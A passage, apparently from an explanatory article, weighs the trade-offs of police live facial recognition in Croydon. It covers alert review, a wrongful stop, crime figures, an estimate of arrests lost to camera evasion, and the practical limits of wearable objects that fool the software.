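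Police also cite officers' review of each alert as a safeguard, and Chiswick says that no false alert has led to an arrest. Officers stopped Thompson but didn't arrest him, so his case is consistent with that claim, but the claim leaves out the harm of a wrongful stop. The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area during the pilot compared with the previous year, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

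The two sides have different people in mind. Suppose 1% of the 470,000 people in the Croydon figures had dodged the cameras, along with half of the 173 whom police arrested. About 98% of these roughly 4,800 people would not have been among the 173, but the police would still have lost half their arrests. Whether the privacy gained is worth that loss depends on how serious the offences are, whether the police really delete the data and who can be put on the watchlist.

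For now, the objects people wear to dodge face recognition are limited by how conspicuous they are. Wei and colleagues argue that whether someone can use such an object depends partly on its legality and on the suspicion and unwanted attention it attracts, however well it fools the software.
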